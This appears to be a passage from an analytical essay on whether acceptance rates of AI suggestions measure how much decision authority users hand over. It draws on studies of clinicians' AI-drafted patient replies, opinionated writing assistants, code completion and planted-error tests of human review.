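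A second approach is to generate drafts without showing them to anyone. A hospital can run the model over last year's messages and compare each draft with the reply the clinician sent. This costs little and carries no risk to patients, though old replies may depend on facts the model can't see. The remaining option is to pay people to write replies independently, which gives a cleaner comparison but takes them away from their normal work.

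### Drafts that clinicians never saw

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used both archived and commissioned replies. They started from 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff at a rural American hospital system, set most of them aside for training, and built three test sets:

- 300 real messages with the replies that 196 clinicians had sent in the course of their work.
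- 300 real messages with new replies by four nurses, whom the researchers asked what they would write with unlimited time.
- 100 partly synthetic messages with new replies by three clinicians, which the researchers could release publicly.

Six language models then drafted replies to the messages, using the patient's text and a summary of the medical record. To protect patients' privacy, the three larger models (from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) worked only on the synthetic messages.

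The content-level score measures how much the draft and the clinician's reply overlap in meaning. Software splits the reply into sentences and looks for a counterpart to each in the draft. Two passages match if the clinician "would not have to rewrite this content" to convey the same meaning. For instance, "Have you eaten anything out of the ordinary for you?" matches a draft's question about recent changes in diet. Reply sentences without a counterpart count as expected additions, and unmatched parts of the draft count as expected deletions.

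If a ten-sentence draft and a five-sentence reply have two matching sentences, recall is 40% (the share of the reply that matches the draft) and precision is 20% (the share of the draft that matches the reply). The content-level edit-F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 27%, and is high only if both are high. The theme-level score works similarly but compares only the kinds of content, using eight themes such as empathy, questions about symptoms, medical assessment and contingency planning.

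The matching model was right in 96% of a small set of cases that people had checked. The theme classifier was less reliable, with an F1 of 0.82.

| Draft | Compared with | Content precision | Content recall | Content edit-F1 | Theme edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, no adaptation | Replies actually sent | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Small models, trained on past replies | Replies actually sent | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
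| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told about the themes | Replies to synthetic messages | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Another clinician's reply | Replies to 40 synthetic messages | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The last row is the most useful. Seegmiller and colleagues had one physician and two nurses answer the same 40 messages, then treated each person's reply as a draft for each of the others. A colleague's reply scored 0.24 for content, and the best commercial model scored 0.26. With only three clinicians, that difference is not meaningful. But the scores do show that a low match between a draft and a clinician's reply isn't a sign of a bad model, because a competent colleague's reply matches no better.

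One patient with bad seasonal allergies asked for something stronger or an appointment. One clinician asked what the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked about fever, breathing and recent medication changes, and told the patient to call for an appointment. Clinicians differed most on treatment plans and what to do if things got worse. On those themes, one clinician's reply predicted another's poorly, with scores of 0.07 and 0.06.

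These results make it less likely that accepted drafts mostly contain what the clinician would have said anyway. The relevant measure for displacement is precision, the fraction of the draft that the clinician's own reply would have contained. It was about a fifth at best for a commercial model, and 6% to 15% when drafts were compared with the replies clinicians actually sent. If a clinician kept such a draft unchanged, most of its sentences would be there because of the system.

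The drafts also contained more answers and fewer questions than the clinicians' replies. Without adaptation, the small models included a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. The 36% is probably higher than in ordinary practice, because many of the commissioned replies came from a form with a separate box for each theme. Even so, a clinician who sent such a draft unchanged would often be answering when they would otherwise have asked a question.

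The clinicians in this study wrote their replies without seeing or editing any AI draft, and software estimated the edits that would turn one text into the other. The paper's "25–26% reduction in clinician edits" is such an estimate, and Dartmouth describes measuring real editing time as future work. Some accounts nevertheless suggest that clinicians edited the drafts. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a draft advises a woman with constant nausea about her diet, and "a physician replaced that" with a question about pregnancy. ICT&health's *Onderzoek*, in the Dutch trade press, reports that correcting AI texts often took doctors longer than writing their own. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), a co-author more accurately described comparing what the AI wrote with what the clinician wrote.

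The lack of editing in Seegmiller and colleagues' study is its great strength for estimating a match rate. Once a doctor has seen a draft, her reply may resemble it because she saw it, and their comparison avoids this problem. But it can't show how much of a draft clinicians would delete. A doctor who would never have thought to add a sentence about rest may well leave it in when she sees it, and this is the kind of displacement premise 2 is about.

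### Choosing a level of description

The formula is hard to apply to text of this length because the result depends on what counts as a match. Two people never write the same 50 words, and neither does one person on two different days, so if a match requires identical wording, the match rate for draft replies is zero and every acceptance counts as displacement. If any polite answer to the patient is a match, the rate is close to 100% and almost none do. Seegmiller and colleagues' figures for pairs of clinicians rise from 0.24 to 0.62 when the comparison moves from content to themes.

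As the objection says, a match rate means nothing without a stated level of description, but that doesn't make the choice of level arbitrary. Suppose that, without a draft, the doctor with the dizzy patient would have written, "Stay on 10 mg, but measure your blood pressure before each dose."

| Level of description | Does the draft match? |
|---|---|
| Exact words | No |
| Theme (an instruction about medication) | Yes |
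| The dose | Yes |
| Everything the patient should do | No, because the draft leaves out the measurement |

Someone who wants to know who decided the dose should compare the dose, which would have been the same without the draft. Comparing exact wording is far too strict, and comparing themes is too loose, since a draft that halved the dose would still match. Seegmiller and colleagues' content level comes closer, but it counts "thank you for your message" as much as an instruction. A list of decisions works better, as it did for edits, provided someone draws it up before looking at any drafts.

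The last row of the table shows displacement by omission. The doctor could agree with every sentence in the draft and, by accepting it, still fail to advise the patient to measure her blood pressure. An analysis that checks only the sentences in the draft would miss this omission. Recall detects it by counting the parts of the clinician's own reply that are missing from the draft.

The acceptance rate and the match rate also have to use the same unit. Stanford's clinicians started an average of 20% of their replies from a draft, and about 20% of the content in Gemini's drafts had a counterpart in a clinician's reply. Subtracting one from the other gives a displacement of zero, but this result is meaningless because the first figure is a share of whole replies and the second is a share of sentences.

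For short completions, these problems mostly disappear. There are only so many ways to finish `client_conn.se`, so "exact text, ignoring spaces" is a workable definition of a match. For long texts, the measurement also includes the natural variation in what one person writes. The most helpful baseline would be the same clinician answering the same message twice, a few weeks apart. Seegmiller and colleagues compared only different clinicians, so their figures can't be used to separate lasting differences of judgment from ordinary day-to-day variation in a clinician's replies.

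### The same doctors with and without a draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, came closer to observing displacement because its doctors wrote replies both with and without the model. It used GPT-4 in 2023, which is now several generations old, so the error rates are mostly of historical interest.

Six radiation oncologists worked with 100 simulated messages from cancer patients. In the first stage, they answered as they normally would. In the second, they received drafts from GPT-4 and edited them until they were acceptable to send. Each doctor answered 26 messages in each stage. Other physicians then sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories, such as education, self-care advice and instructions to come in for an examination.

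Replies that doctors wrote without AI averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for the AI drafts and 160 for the drafts after editing. The edited replies contained much the same kinds of content as the drafts (no significant difference, p = 0.81) and were clearly different from the replies written without AI. Compared with those replies, the drafts included more patient education and more advice about what to do if symptoms changed, but less often included an instruction to come in or a statement of what the doctor would do next.

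Doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited drafts than when they wrote replies by hand. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they agree completely. It was 0.10 for replies written by hand and 0.52 for edited drafts. This is hard to explain if the drafts only saved typing, because one draft can't match two doctors who would have written different things. If two doctors would give the same advice for 40% of messages, for example, even the best possible draft matches each of them only 70% of the time on average, since it can match both in those cases and at most one of them in the rest. When doctors who disagree on their own begin to agree after seeing the same text, the text has almost certainly changed what at least one of them wrote.

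Chen and colleagues conclude that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own, and they ask how far this is still decision support. Their design exaggerates the effect in one respect, because the doctors were asked to make each draft acceptable, which is a lower standard than making it what they would have written. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing, while 7% would have been unsafe to send unedited. The doctors also always wrote without AI first, so some of the difference may come from the order of the stages.

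In live use, clinicians can decline a draft, and they probably accept the ones closest to what they had in mind. Accepted drafts at Stanford or NYU therefore presumably replaced less of what the clinician would have written, on average, than the drafts in this experiment. Even allowing generously for that, premise 2 seems much more likely to hold for long clinical drafts than for the ends of lines of code, at least for the content of the reply. Much of the added content was education and advice, and a doctor who leaves in a paragraph about skin care has let the system add to the reply but hasn't necessarily let it decide the treatment.

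The oncologists had no button for starting from a blank reply, so the experiment can't show how reading a draft affects a doctor who rejects it and writes her own reply.

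## How suggestions influence people who do not accept them

A doctor who rejects a draft and writes her own reply has usually read the draft first. Under Premise 3, reading it does not affect what she writes. If it does, the acceptance rate leaves out part of the system's influence.

A suggestion could give a user an idea or push her towards an opinion even if she rejects it. If the software offers several options, that list could limit which options she considers. A draft could also leave out something she would otherwise have mentioned, without her noticing.

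### Suggestions with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers instructed the model to argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad, without telling the participants. Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence, and the participants answered a survey about their own views.

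The assisted groups wrote more in favour of the side that the model's suggestions supported. On a scale where a sentence scores 1 for saying that social media is good, −1 for saying that it is bad and 0 otherwise, each assisted group's average was about 0.29 further towards the model's side than the control group's. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it.

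Most of this shift could have come from accepted text. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, wrote 25% jointly with the model and accepted 11.5% whole. If their own sentences matched the control group's, which averaged about −0.1, the effect of accepted text can be estimated from how often the model's suggestions generally expressed its view. They did so 86% of the time for whole sentences and 62% for sentences the participant had begun. If accepted text followed the same pattern and was otherwise neutral, it alone would move the average by 0.29 in the positive group and 0.22 in the negative one. This estimate is probably too high, because people who already agreed with the model accepted more of its text, and some of that text replaced similar sentences of their own. Even so, the posts are weak evidence against premise 3.

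The survey is more informative because participants answered it without suggestions. Of those who had received suggestions favouring social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assisted groups moved towards the view in their suggestions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But people who accept a suggested sentence may then persuade themselves that it is true, an explanation that Jakesch and colleagues take seriously. About a quarter of the assisted participants accepted no suggestions. If the suggestions had no effect on them, a rise of 13 percentage points among the others would still produce the overall rise of 10.

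Comparing that quarter with the control group wouldn't show whether the suggestions influenced them. People who disagreed with the model accepted less, so those who accepted nothing from the positive assistant would include unusually many critics of social media. They could appear uninfluenced even if the suggestions had made their views less critical. A better experiment would show suggestions to a random half of the participants and disable the Tab key, so that nobody could accept any.

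A larger study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, found that AI suggestions changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the views of more than 2,500 participants moved towards the model's bias, and that warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent this.

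The researchers attribute the change in participants' opinions to the fact that they, in effect, write the biased opinions themselves. If so, opinions should shift less among people who accept no suggestions than among people who accept many. But a suggestion, unlike a ready-made argument, arrives while the writer is still working out what to say, and it interrupts even a writer who rejects it. The published averages combine people who accepted many suggestions with people who accepted few, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on acceptance.

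### A low acceptance rate with heavy use

Low acceptance rates can be a misleading way to identify people who accept little, as Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) show in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random 65 of the 118 received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

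These 65 people accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, yet on average the accepted text made up 53% of the Indian participants' essays and 42% of the Americans'. The software made a new suggestion whenever a writer paused for a tenth of a second, so people kept typing past most of them. More than two thirds of the rejected suggestions were on screen for less than half a second. The 1,476 acceptances come to nearly six per essay, enough to fill half of a text not much longer than the 50-word minimum.

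The suggestions made the two groups write more alike. Agarwal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' more than the reverse. Software that guessed the writer's country from the leave emails was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them.

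The effect therefore occurred at a low acceptance rate, but the comparisons pool all the assisted essays, and about half the words in those essays came from the model. Accepted text could account for the whole result. A person who accepted 12% of the suggestions in this experiment was a heavy user of the system, so testing premise 3 requires selecting people by how much of the model's text they kept.

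### Drafts that doctors read and rejected

In hospitals, the best evidence on the effect of merely having drafts comes from Tai-Seale and colleagues' trial, for which 52 physicians at UC San Diego volunteered. The researchers gave drafts to a random 25 of them immediately and to the other 27 three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who never had drafts. They analysed all 10,679 replies, so their results include any influence the drafts had on replies that physicians wrote from scratch.

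| Outcome | Change with access to drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading before starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time from starting the reply to sending it | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Physicians spent longer reading, wrote longer replies and did not clearly save time writing. The extra reading is consistent with physicians looking at drafts before deciding whether to use them. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that got drafts first. The drafts may not explain all of that increase, because the other group's median rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the three weeks before it had any drafts. The analysis adjusts for trends that affected everyone, but volunteers may have become more attentive simply because they were in a trial.

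The replies could have become longer even if rejected drafts had no influence. If physicians started one reply in five from a draft, as they did at Stanford, and wrote the rest as before, the draft-based replies would have to be a little over twice the usual length to produce the overall increase. That is plausible, since the drafts about the elbow and the trip to Thailand were about 500 and 770 characters long, while the typical reply from the first group was 214 characters before the trial.

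The trial shows that drafts take up physicians' attention, probably including the drafts they reject, but it doesn't show that reading a rejected draft changes the advice.

### Choosing from a menu

Smart Reply discards many replies from its fixed stock before showing someone three options. The 2017 version that Henderson and colleagues describe narrowed the stock to the hundred or so replies that best suited the message, then dropped near-duplicates. It also added a refusal to a menu of acceptances, and a positive reply to two negative ones.

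These rules for variety depend on someone's view of which differences matter. *A comprehensive study of on-device NLP applications* (2024) explains that each reply in the stock was assigned an intent in advance. A menu that varies by intent can include replies for accepting and declining an invitation but none for arriving late, suggesting another day or asking who else is coming.

When someone taps one of three suggestions, a log that counts each suggestion separately would record the other two as rejections. Those two still helped frame the question as one of yes or no.

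Political scientists call the power to choose the options agenda control. In the standard account (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), an official who wants to spend as much as possible must put a budget to a vote. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 per person and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will accept any budget closer to $100 than the fallback is.

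| Fallback if voters refuse | Largest budget they will accept |
|---|---|
| $90 | Just under $110 |
| $60 | Just under $140 |
| $20 | Just under $180 |

With a fallback of $20, the official can get almost twice what the voter wants. Nobody has misled the voter or changed her mind, and she may have studied the proposal carefully. The picture of authority taken from Aghion and Tirole doesn't cover this case, because in it a principal who has done her research always gets her favourite project. Romer and Rosenthal's voter is just as well informed, but she can't choose her favourite because it isn't on the ballot.

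People who don't want a suggested reply can type their own. Someone who wants to write "yes, but I'll be late" can do so in a few seconds, so the suggestions have little influence on what she sends. If typing is awkward, perhaps because she is standing on a crowded train with one hand free, she may tap "Sure, I'll be there." and explain later. Drafts of longer replies can have more influence, since physicians in the UC San Diego trial typically took about a minute to write a reply before they had drafts. A busy doctor might accept any draft close enough to what she wanted to say that replacing it isn't worth a minute's work.

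In this account, a menu of suggested replies influences a person who types her own only if it changes what she thinks of saying. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, looked for such changes in conversations where people could use suggested replies. According to the review *Human 2.0?*, having suggestions made the conversations faster, and negative suggestions made their emotional tone more negative. These effects remained when the researchers excluded the AI-generated text from the analysis, so the words people typed themselves had also changed.

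This is the most direct evidence against premise 3, though it doesn't fully isolate the effect of rejected suggestions. A person who taps one suggested reply may type the next in the same mood. Or her partner may tap a curt suggestion, and she may type something curt in return. In both cases, what she types is influenced by a suggestion that somebody accepted. An experiment could rule out both by giving suggestions to only one person in each pair and examining what that person types before tapping any.

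### What a suggestion leaves out

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to each write captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. For four captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another four, it showed them only when the model was confident, and for the rest it showed none. The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. This measure depends only on the finished caption, so they could compare captions whether people had tapped or typed the words.

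When suggestions were always visible, captions contained an average of 5.6 words that the model hadn't predicted, compared with 6.7 without suggestions. The number of predictable words hardly changed, at 8.3 and 7.9, and that difference could be due to chance. The main effect was therefore that people used fewer unpredictable words. In an exploratory analysis, the missing words appeared to include adjectives, especially colours.

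One possible explanation, from Arnold and colleagues, is that a suggestion can lead people to skip a word they were about to type. Suppose someone is about to type "on a green tennis court", and after "a" the keyboard suggests "tennis". She accepts it and leaves out "green". The log records one accepted word, which she was going to use anyway. By the test in premise 2, "tennis" displaced nothing, yet the caption has lost a detail. If she had noticed the suggestion and typed "tennis" by hand, the log would show a rejection, and the colour would still be missing. Of the captions people wrote without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where a suggestion could have prompted this kind of skip.

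Hiding the less confident suggestions made little difference to how predictable the captions were. Arnold and colleagues set the confidence threshold to hide about half of the suggestions. Captions then had 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than captions written without suggestions, compared with 1.1 fewer when suggestions were always visible. Such a filter would normally raise the acceptance rate, but here it seems to have left most of the suggestions' influence in place.

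The experiment provides little evidence about people who ignore suggestions altogether, because every participant used at least one, and the software prompted anyone who used none in a practice round to try again. Losing an adjective from a caption also matters little, but suggestions could lead people to leave more important details out of longer texts. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, one Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another, writing with suggestions, described lights, sweets and family gatherings. The assisted essay left out the worship, although its writer found every statement in it acceptable.

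*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which suggesting entire emails turned people into editors, who finished faster, while suggesting single sentences left them with a stronger sense of agency and more original content. Whole drafts may also make omissions harder to notice, because an editor works through the sentences already there and nothing draws attention to what is missing.

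AI-drafted replies to patients rarely ask questions. In one of the 23 studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), AI and clinician replies to 50 messages from unhappy patients also recommended different next steps. A doctor who reads an AI draft but starts from a blank reply might still treat the draft as a checklist and forget an instruction that it left out.

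A hospital could test for this by giving drafts to a random half of its doctors. Suppose that doctors without drafts ask dizzy patients to measure their blood pressure in 40% of replies. The drafts never mention measurement, and the doctors who receive them start 20% of their replies from one. Even if all of those replies would otherwise have asked for a measurement, accepting the drafts could lower the figure by only 20 points. If it falls from 40% to 15%, then in at least 5 of every 100 replies, the doctor rejected the draft but still left out a request they would otherwise have made. Accepted drafts alone could explain a fall of 20 points or less, so the test can show that premise 3 is false but not that it is true.

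### When influence becomes authority

One objection is that the influence of rejected suggestions does not show who is in charge, because everything people read influences what they write. A patient's message affects the doctor's reply far more than any suggested draft does, and a colleague's remark over lunch may change the treatment, but nobody would say that the patient or the colleague made the decision.

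The objection is right that influence alone doesn't transfer decision authority, and this holds even when the influence is strong. Biased suggestions may persuade people more than ready-made arguments do, but an excellent textbook is also very persuasive, and a doctor who learns from one still makes her own decisions.

A rejected suggestion takes a decision away from someone only if she would have decided differently without it and never considered the point on which it influenced her. The elbow case fails the second condition because, although the draft may have brought up x-rays, the physician considered them and gave a reason for waiting. If a doctor never thinks of measuring blood pressure because the draft doesn't mention it, both conditions hold, and the system has in effect decided that the patient won't measure it. The same is true when a menu keeps someone from thinking of a reply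 she would have preferred. If she thinks of it but can't be bothered to type it, the menu still has some influence on the result, though she has chosen convenience herself.

By this standard, Jakesch and colleagues' survey gives partial evidence of lost control. Participants got an assistant at random, and roughly ten more people in every hundred called social media good after writing with the one that favoured it. Few knew about this influence. Among participants who disagreed with their assistant, only about 20% thought it had inspired or changed their argument, and more than half called its suggestions balanced. People can't correct for a slant they don't know about. But participants may still have thought hard about social media, and the survey can't distinguish those who weighed one-sided arguments from those who absorbed an opinion without weighing any.

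The condition also limits how much to add to an acceptance rate. For the programmer who accepted 60 of 100 suggestions, the system had decided 8 of the accepted ones, and 10 of the rejected ones influenced her code. Suppose 7 of those 10 gave her ideas that she then thought through, while the other 3 led her straight to one method when she would otherwise have considered and preferred another. Only those 3 count towards the system's authority, which raises its total from 8 decisions to 11.

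## Whether a wrong suggestion would have been stopped

In 8 of those 11 decisions, the programmer accepted a suggestion without examining it closely enough to catch a mistake. Premise 4 holds only if every acceptance is like this. As long as the suggestions are good, nobody can tell a person who examines them from one who doesn't, because both accept them. The woman who accepted "I'll send it on Friday" without reading it would also have accepted "I'll send it on Thursday". Who was in control therefore depends on whether the person would have accepted a wrong suggestion, meaning one she would reject if she examined it properly.

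### Two reviewers

Suppose Ruth reviews 100 suggestions. She accepts 92 and stops the other 8, which are wrong. Daniel reviews 100 suggestions from a much worse system, and 70 of them are wrong. He accepts 40, including 28 of the wrong ones.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 92 of 92 | 12 of 30 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0 of 8 | 28 of 70 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 40% |
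| Miss rate (share of wrong suggestions accepted) | 0% | 40% |

Ruth let no wrong suggestion through, so she kept control of all 100 decisions, even though, measured by acceptance rates, she handed over more than twice as much authority as Daniel. Daniel accepts sound and wrong suggestions equally often, as if he were choosing at random, so he lets some of the system's mistakes into the output.

If Ruth and Daniel swapped systems and kept their habits, Ruth would accept only the 30 sound suggestions, while Daniel would still accept 40. Ruth's acceptance rate would fall from 92% to 30% even though she would be working just as carefully.

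More generally, let *q* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *h* the share of sound suggestions a person accepts, and *f* the miss rate. The acceptance rate is

*A* = (1 − *q*)*h* + *qf*

If 2% of suggestions are wrong and a user accepts 90% of the sound ones, her acceptance rate is 88.2% if she rejects every wrong suggestion and 90.2% if she accepts them all. That two-point difference is smaller than the difference between Copilot's acceptance rates during working hours and at weekends. It shrinks as a system makes fewer errors, so the acceptance rate becomes a weaker measure of whether anyone is checking the suggestions.

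Researchers can measure *f* directly with a planted-error test, in which they show people deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many are accepted. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who checks a share *E* of proposals accepts a share 1 − *E* of the planted ones, which is also the adviser's real authority. The acceptance rate does not measure this share, since the four principals who all had a rate of 85% would accept 80%, 70%, 25% and none of the planted proposals.

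The miss rate for planted errors is an imperfect estimate of how often people don't check suggestions. People probably check suggestions that look odd more often than others, so a planted error may get more attention than an ordinary suggestion would, which makes the estimate too low. They can also check a suggestion carefully and still miss the error, which makes the estimate too high.

The test also needs many wrong suggestions. Ruth stopped all eight, but someone who misses a quarter of wrong suggestions will still stop eight in a row 10% of the time. To be 95% confident that her miss rate is below 5%, an observer would have to see her stop 59 in a row.

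### Errors in draft replies to patients

Biro and colleagues ran a test of this kind on doctors and described it in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, edited the drafts as needed and "sent" them in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

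- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. The physicians nevertheless rated the drafts very favourably.

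| | Share of the 20 physicians |
|---|---|
| Found the drafts helpful | 95% |
| Found them trustworthy | 90% |
| Said they reduced mental workload | 80% |
| Found them safe to use | 75% |
| Found them empathetic | 75% |
| Found them accurate | 70% |
| Adequately corrected any given error | 25% to 35% |
| Corrected all four errors | 5% |

Fifteen physicians called the drafts safe, although at least 14 of them had just sent a patient a faulty message. A physician could reasonably find the drafts helpful overall, since 14 of the 18 had no planted problem. But the ratings show that a user's trust is poor evidence that the user would notice a mistake. This matters for acceptance rates because GitHub offers them to its customers partly as a sign of trust.

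The study also gives a reason to doubt edit rates as a measure of oversight. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to adequately address each error. Since only 7 to 9 sent each faulty draft untouched, 4 to 8 must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted any edit as oversight would conclude that physicians had properly reviewed 55% to 65% of these drafts, roughly twice the share in which they fixed the problem.

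The four errors test different abilities, so we can't conclude that the system had control over two thirds of the replies. A physician who overlooks a misspelt drug name probably wasn't reading closely. With the vaccination error, a physician could read the draft carefully, compare it with what she remembers, and approve it because her own knowledge is equally out of date. She would then have made the same mistake without the draft, so although the error is bad for the patient, the system didn't take the decision away from her.

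A control group of physicians answering the same messages without drafts would help separate these cases. Of the 20 physicians who had the draft, 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. If 5 in 20 would have missed it without the draft, the draft accounts for about 10 of the 15 misses. That would still be a large effect, and it seems plausible, because a physician who starts from a draft about stomach viruses sees an explanation before thinking of her own. Biro and colleagues list this kind of fixation as a possible cause, along with fatigue and too much reliance on automation.

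The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar physicians who would miss it runs from about 43% to 82%. Because no real patient was involved, some physicians may also have taken less care than they would at work.

Ordinary practice might be worse. Biro and colleagues note that people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable, and suggest that the many sound drafts made physicians less vigilant. In their test, 22% of the drafts had a serious error. If live systems make fewer errors, their users have even less reason to stay alert.

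A better system could therefore make patients safer while their doctors give up more control. Suppose a hospital replaces a system that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 2% of the time, and its doctors relax and miss 80% of the wrong drafts instead of 40%. The number of errors reaching patients falls from 4 in every 100 drafts to 1.6. Most hospitals would rightly accept that change. But the doctors now stop only one in five wrong drafts, down from three in five, so the system has considerably more authority than the old one did.

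### Wrong lines in a programming class

The Java students whose acceptance rate was either 25% or 50%, depending on the definition, were also shown deliberately wrong suggestions. Their tool, Clover, worked inside VS Code and used Google's Gemini 3 model. It sometimes planted a line that didn't fit what the student was trying to do. Hutchison and colleagues give the example of a student who needs `count++`, which adds one to a counter, but might see `count--`, which subtracts one. Students passed this "attention check" if they ignored, edited or deleted the line, and failed if they accepted it and left it unchanged.

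The 55 students had up to an hour to solve the "rainfall problem", a common exercise in computing education research. Hutchison and colleagues calculated two rates for each student:

Tab-acceptance rate = suggestions accepted with Tab and left unchanged / suggestions shown

failed-check rate = planted suggestions accepted and left unchanged / planted suggestions shown

Students who accepted more suggestions also tended to fail more checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation would be 1 if both measures put the students in the same order, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

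This result is a serious point in favour of acceptance rates. Students' rank by acceptance rate accounts for about half of the variation in their rank by failed checks (0.73 squared is 0.53). No other behaviour that Hutchison and colleagues describe was nearly as strongly correlated with failed checks. Students who accepted more also looked at suggestions for less time on average (a correlation of −0.47), as one would expect if they weren't reading them. A teacher who could see only the acceptance log would do well to worry first about the students who accepted the most. For a group like this one, premise 4 seems to become more plausible as the acceptance rate rises.

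However, much of the correlation follows from how the rates are defined. A student who accepts every suggestion and changes nothing has a Tab-acceptance rate of 100% and fails every check, while one who accepts nothing passes every check, even if she never reads the suggestions. Unless students can tell planted lines from ordinary ones, those who accept more suggestions will accept more of both.

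The correlation also can't show how good the students were at catching errors. Here are two invented classes of three students each:

| Student | Ordinary lines accepted, both classes | Planted lines accepted, careless class | Planted lines accepted, careful class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Third | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The rank correlation is exactly 1 in both classes. But students in the careless class are as likely to accept a wrong line as a sound one, while those in the careful class are four times as likely to accept a sound line as a wrong one. The third student in the careful class accepts 80% of ordinary suggestions and still catches 80% of the errors, so she has kept far more control than her acceptance rate suggests.

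The real correlation of 0.73 rules out the possibility that heavy accepters in the class caught errors as well as everyone else. It would have been much weaker if many students had been like Ruth. To learn more, researchers would need to compare how often each student accepted planted and ordinary lines. A student who accepts 80% of ordinary lines but 20% of planted ones is reading them, while one who accepts 80% of both probably isn't.

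Students can also accept a wrong line and remove it before they finish the program. Those who failed more checks tended to run their code more often, and Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to find mistakes. This is a sensible way to write code. The failed-check rate correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the number of tests a student's program passed. Of the 55 students, 22 passed all 26 tests, so their finished programs contained no wrong lines that the tests could detect. A student who relies on running the program fails the attention check but doesn't necessarily leave the decision to the system, because they catch the mistake a few minutes later.

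The figure may not hold for professional programmers. The participants were all students in one university course whose instructor normally bans AI tools, and a professional is more likely to notice that a counter is running backwards. Mozannar and colleagues saw that professionals also sometimes put off checking, so a fair test would look at the code they hand over rather than when they press Tab. The correlation also covers only lines that students left unchanged, whereas commercial logs usually count every press of Tab.

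### How long people looked

In the Clover study, viewing time was a much weaker guide to failed checks than acceptance was, although it seems like a more direct sign of review and software can record it without deceiving anybody. The correlation between a student's average viewing time and failed-check rate was −0.26, so students who looked for longer failed somewhat fewer checks. With 55 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this one could well be chance.

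Hutchison and colleagues are inconsistent about whether students who looked longer wrote better programs. In their results, they report a correlation of −0.17 between viewing time and tests passed, meaning students who looked longer tended to do slightly worse, but in their discussion they write that these students did slightly better. The safest reading is that the study found no clear relationship.

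One reason may be that viewing time reflects expertise as well as attention. An experienced programmer can recognise a bad line at once and dismiss it, while a beginner may stare at the same line for twenty seconds without understanding it or recognising that it's wrong. Hutchison and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Prather and colleagues in which suggestions often misled less prepared students, who struggled to tell good ones from bad.

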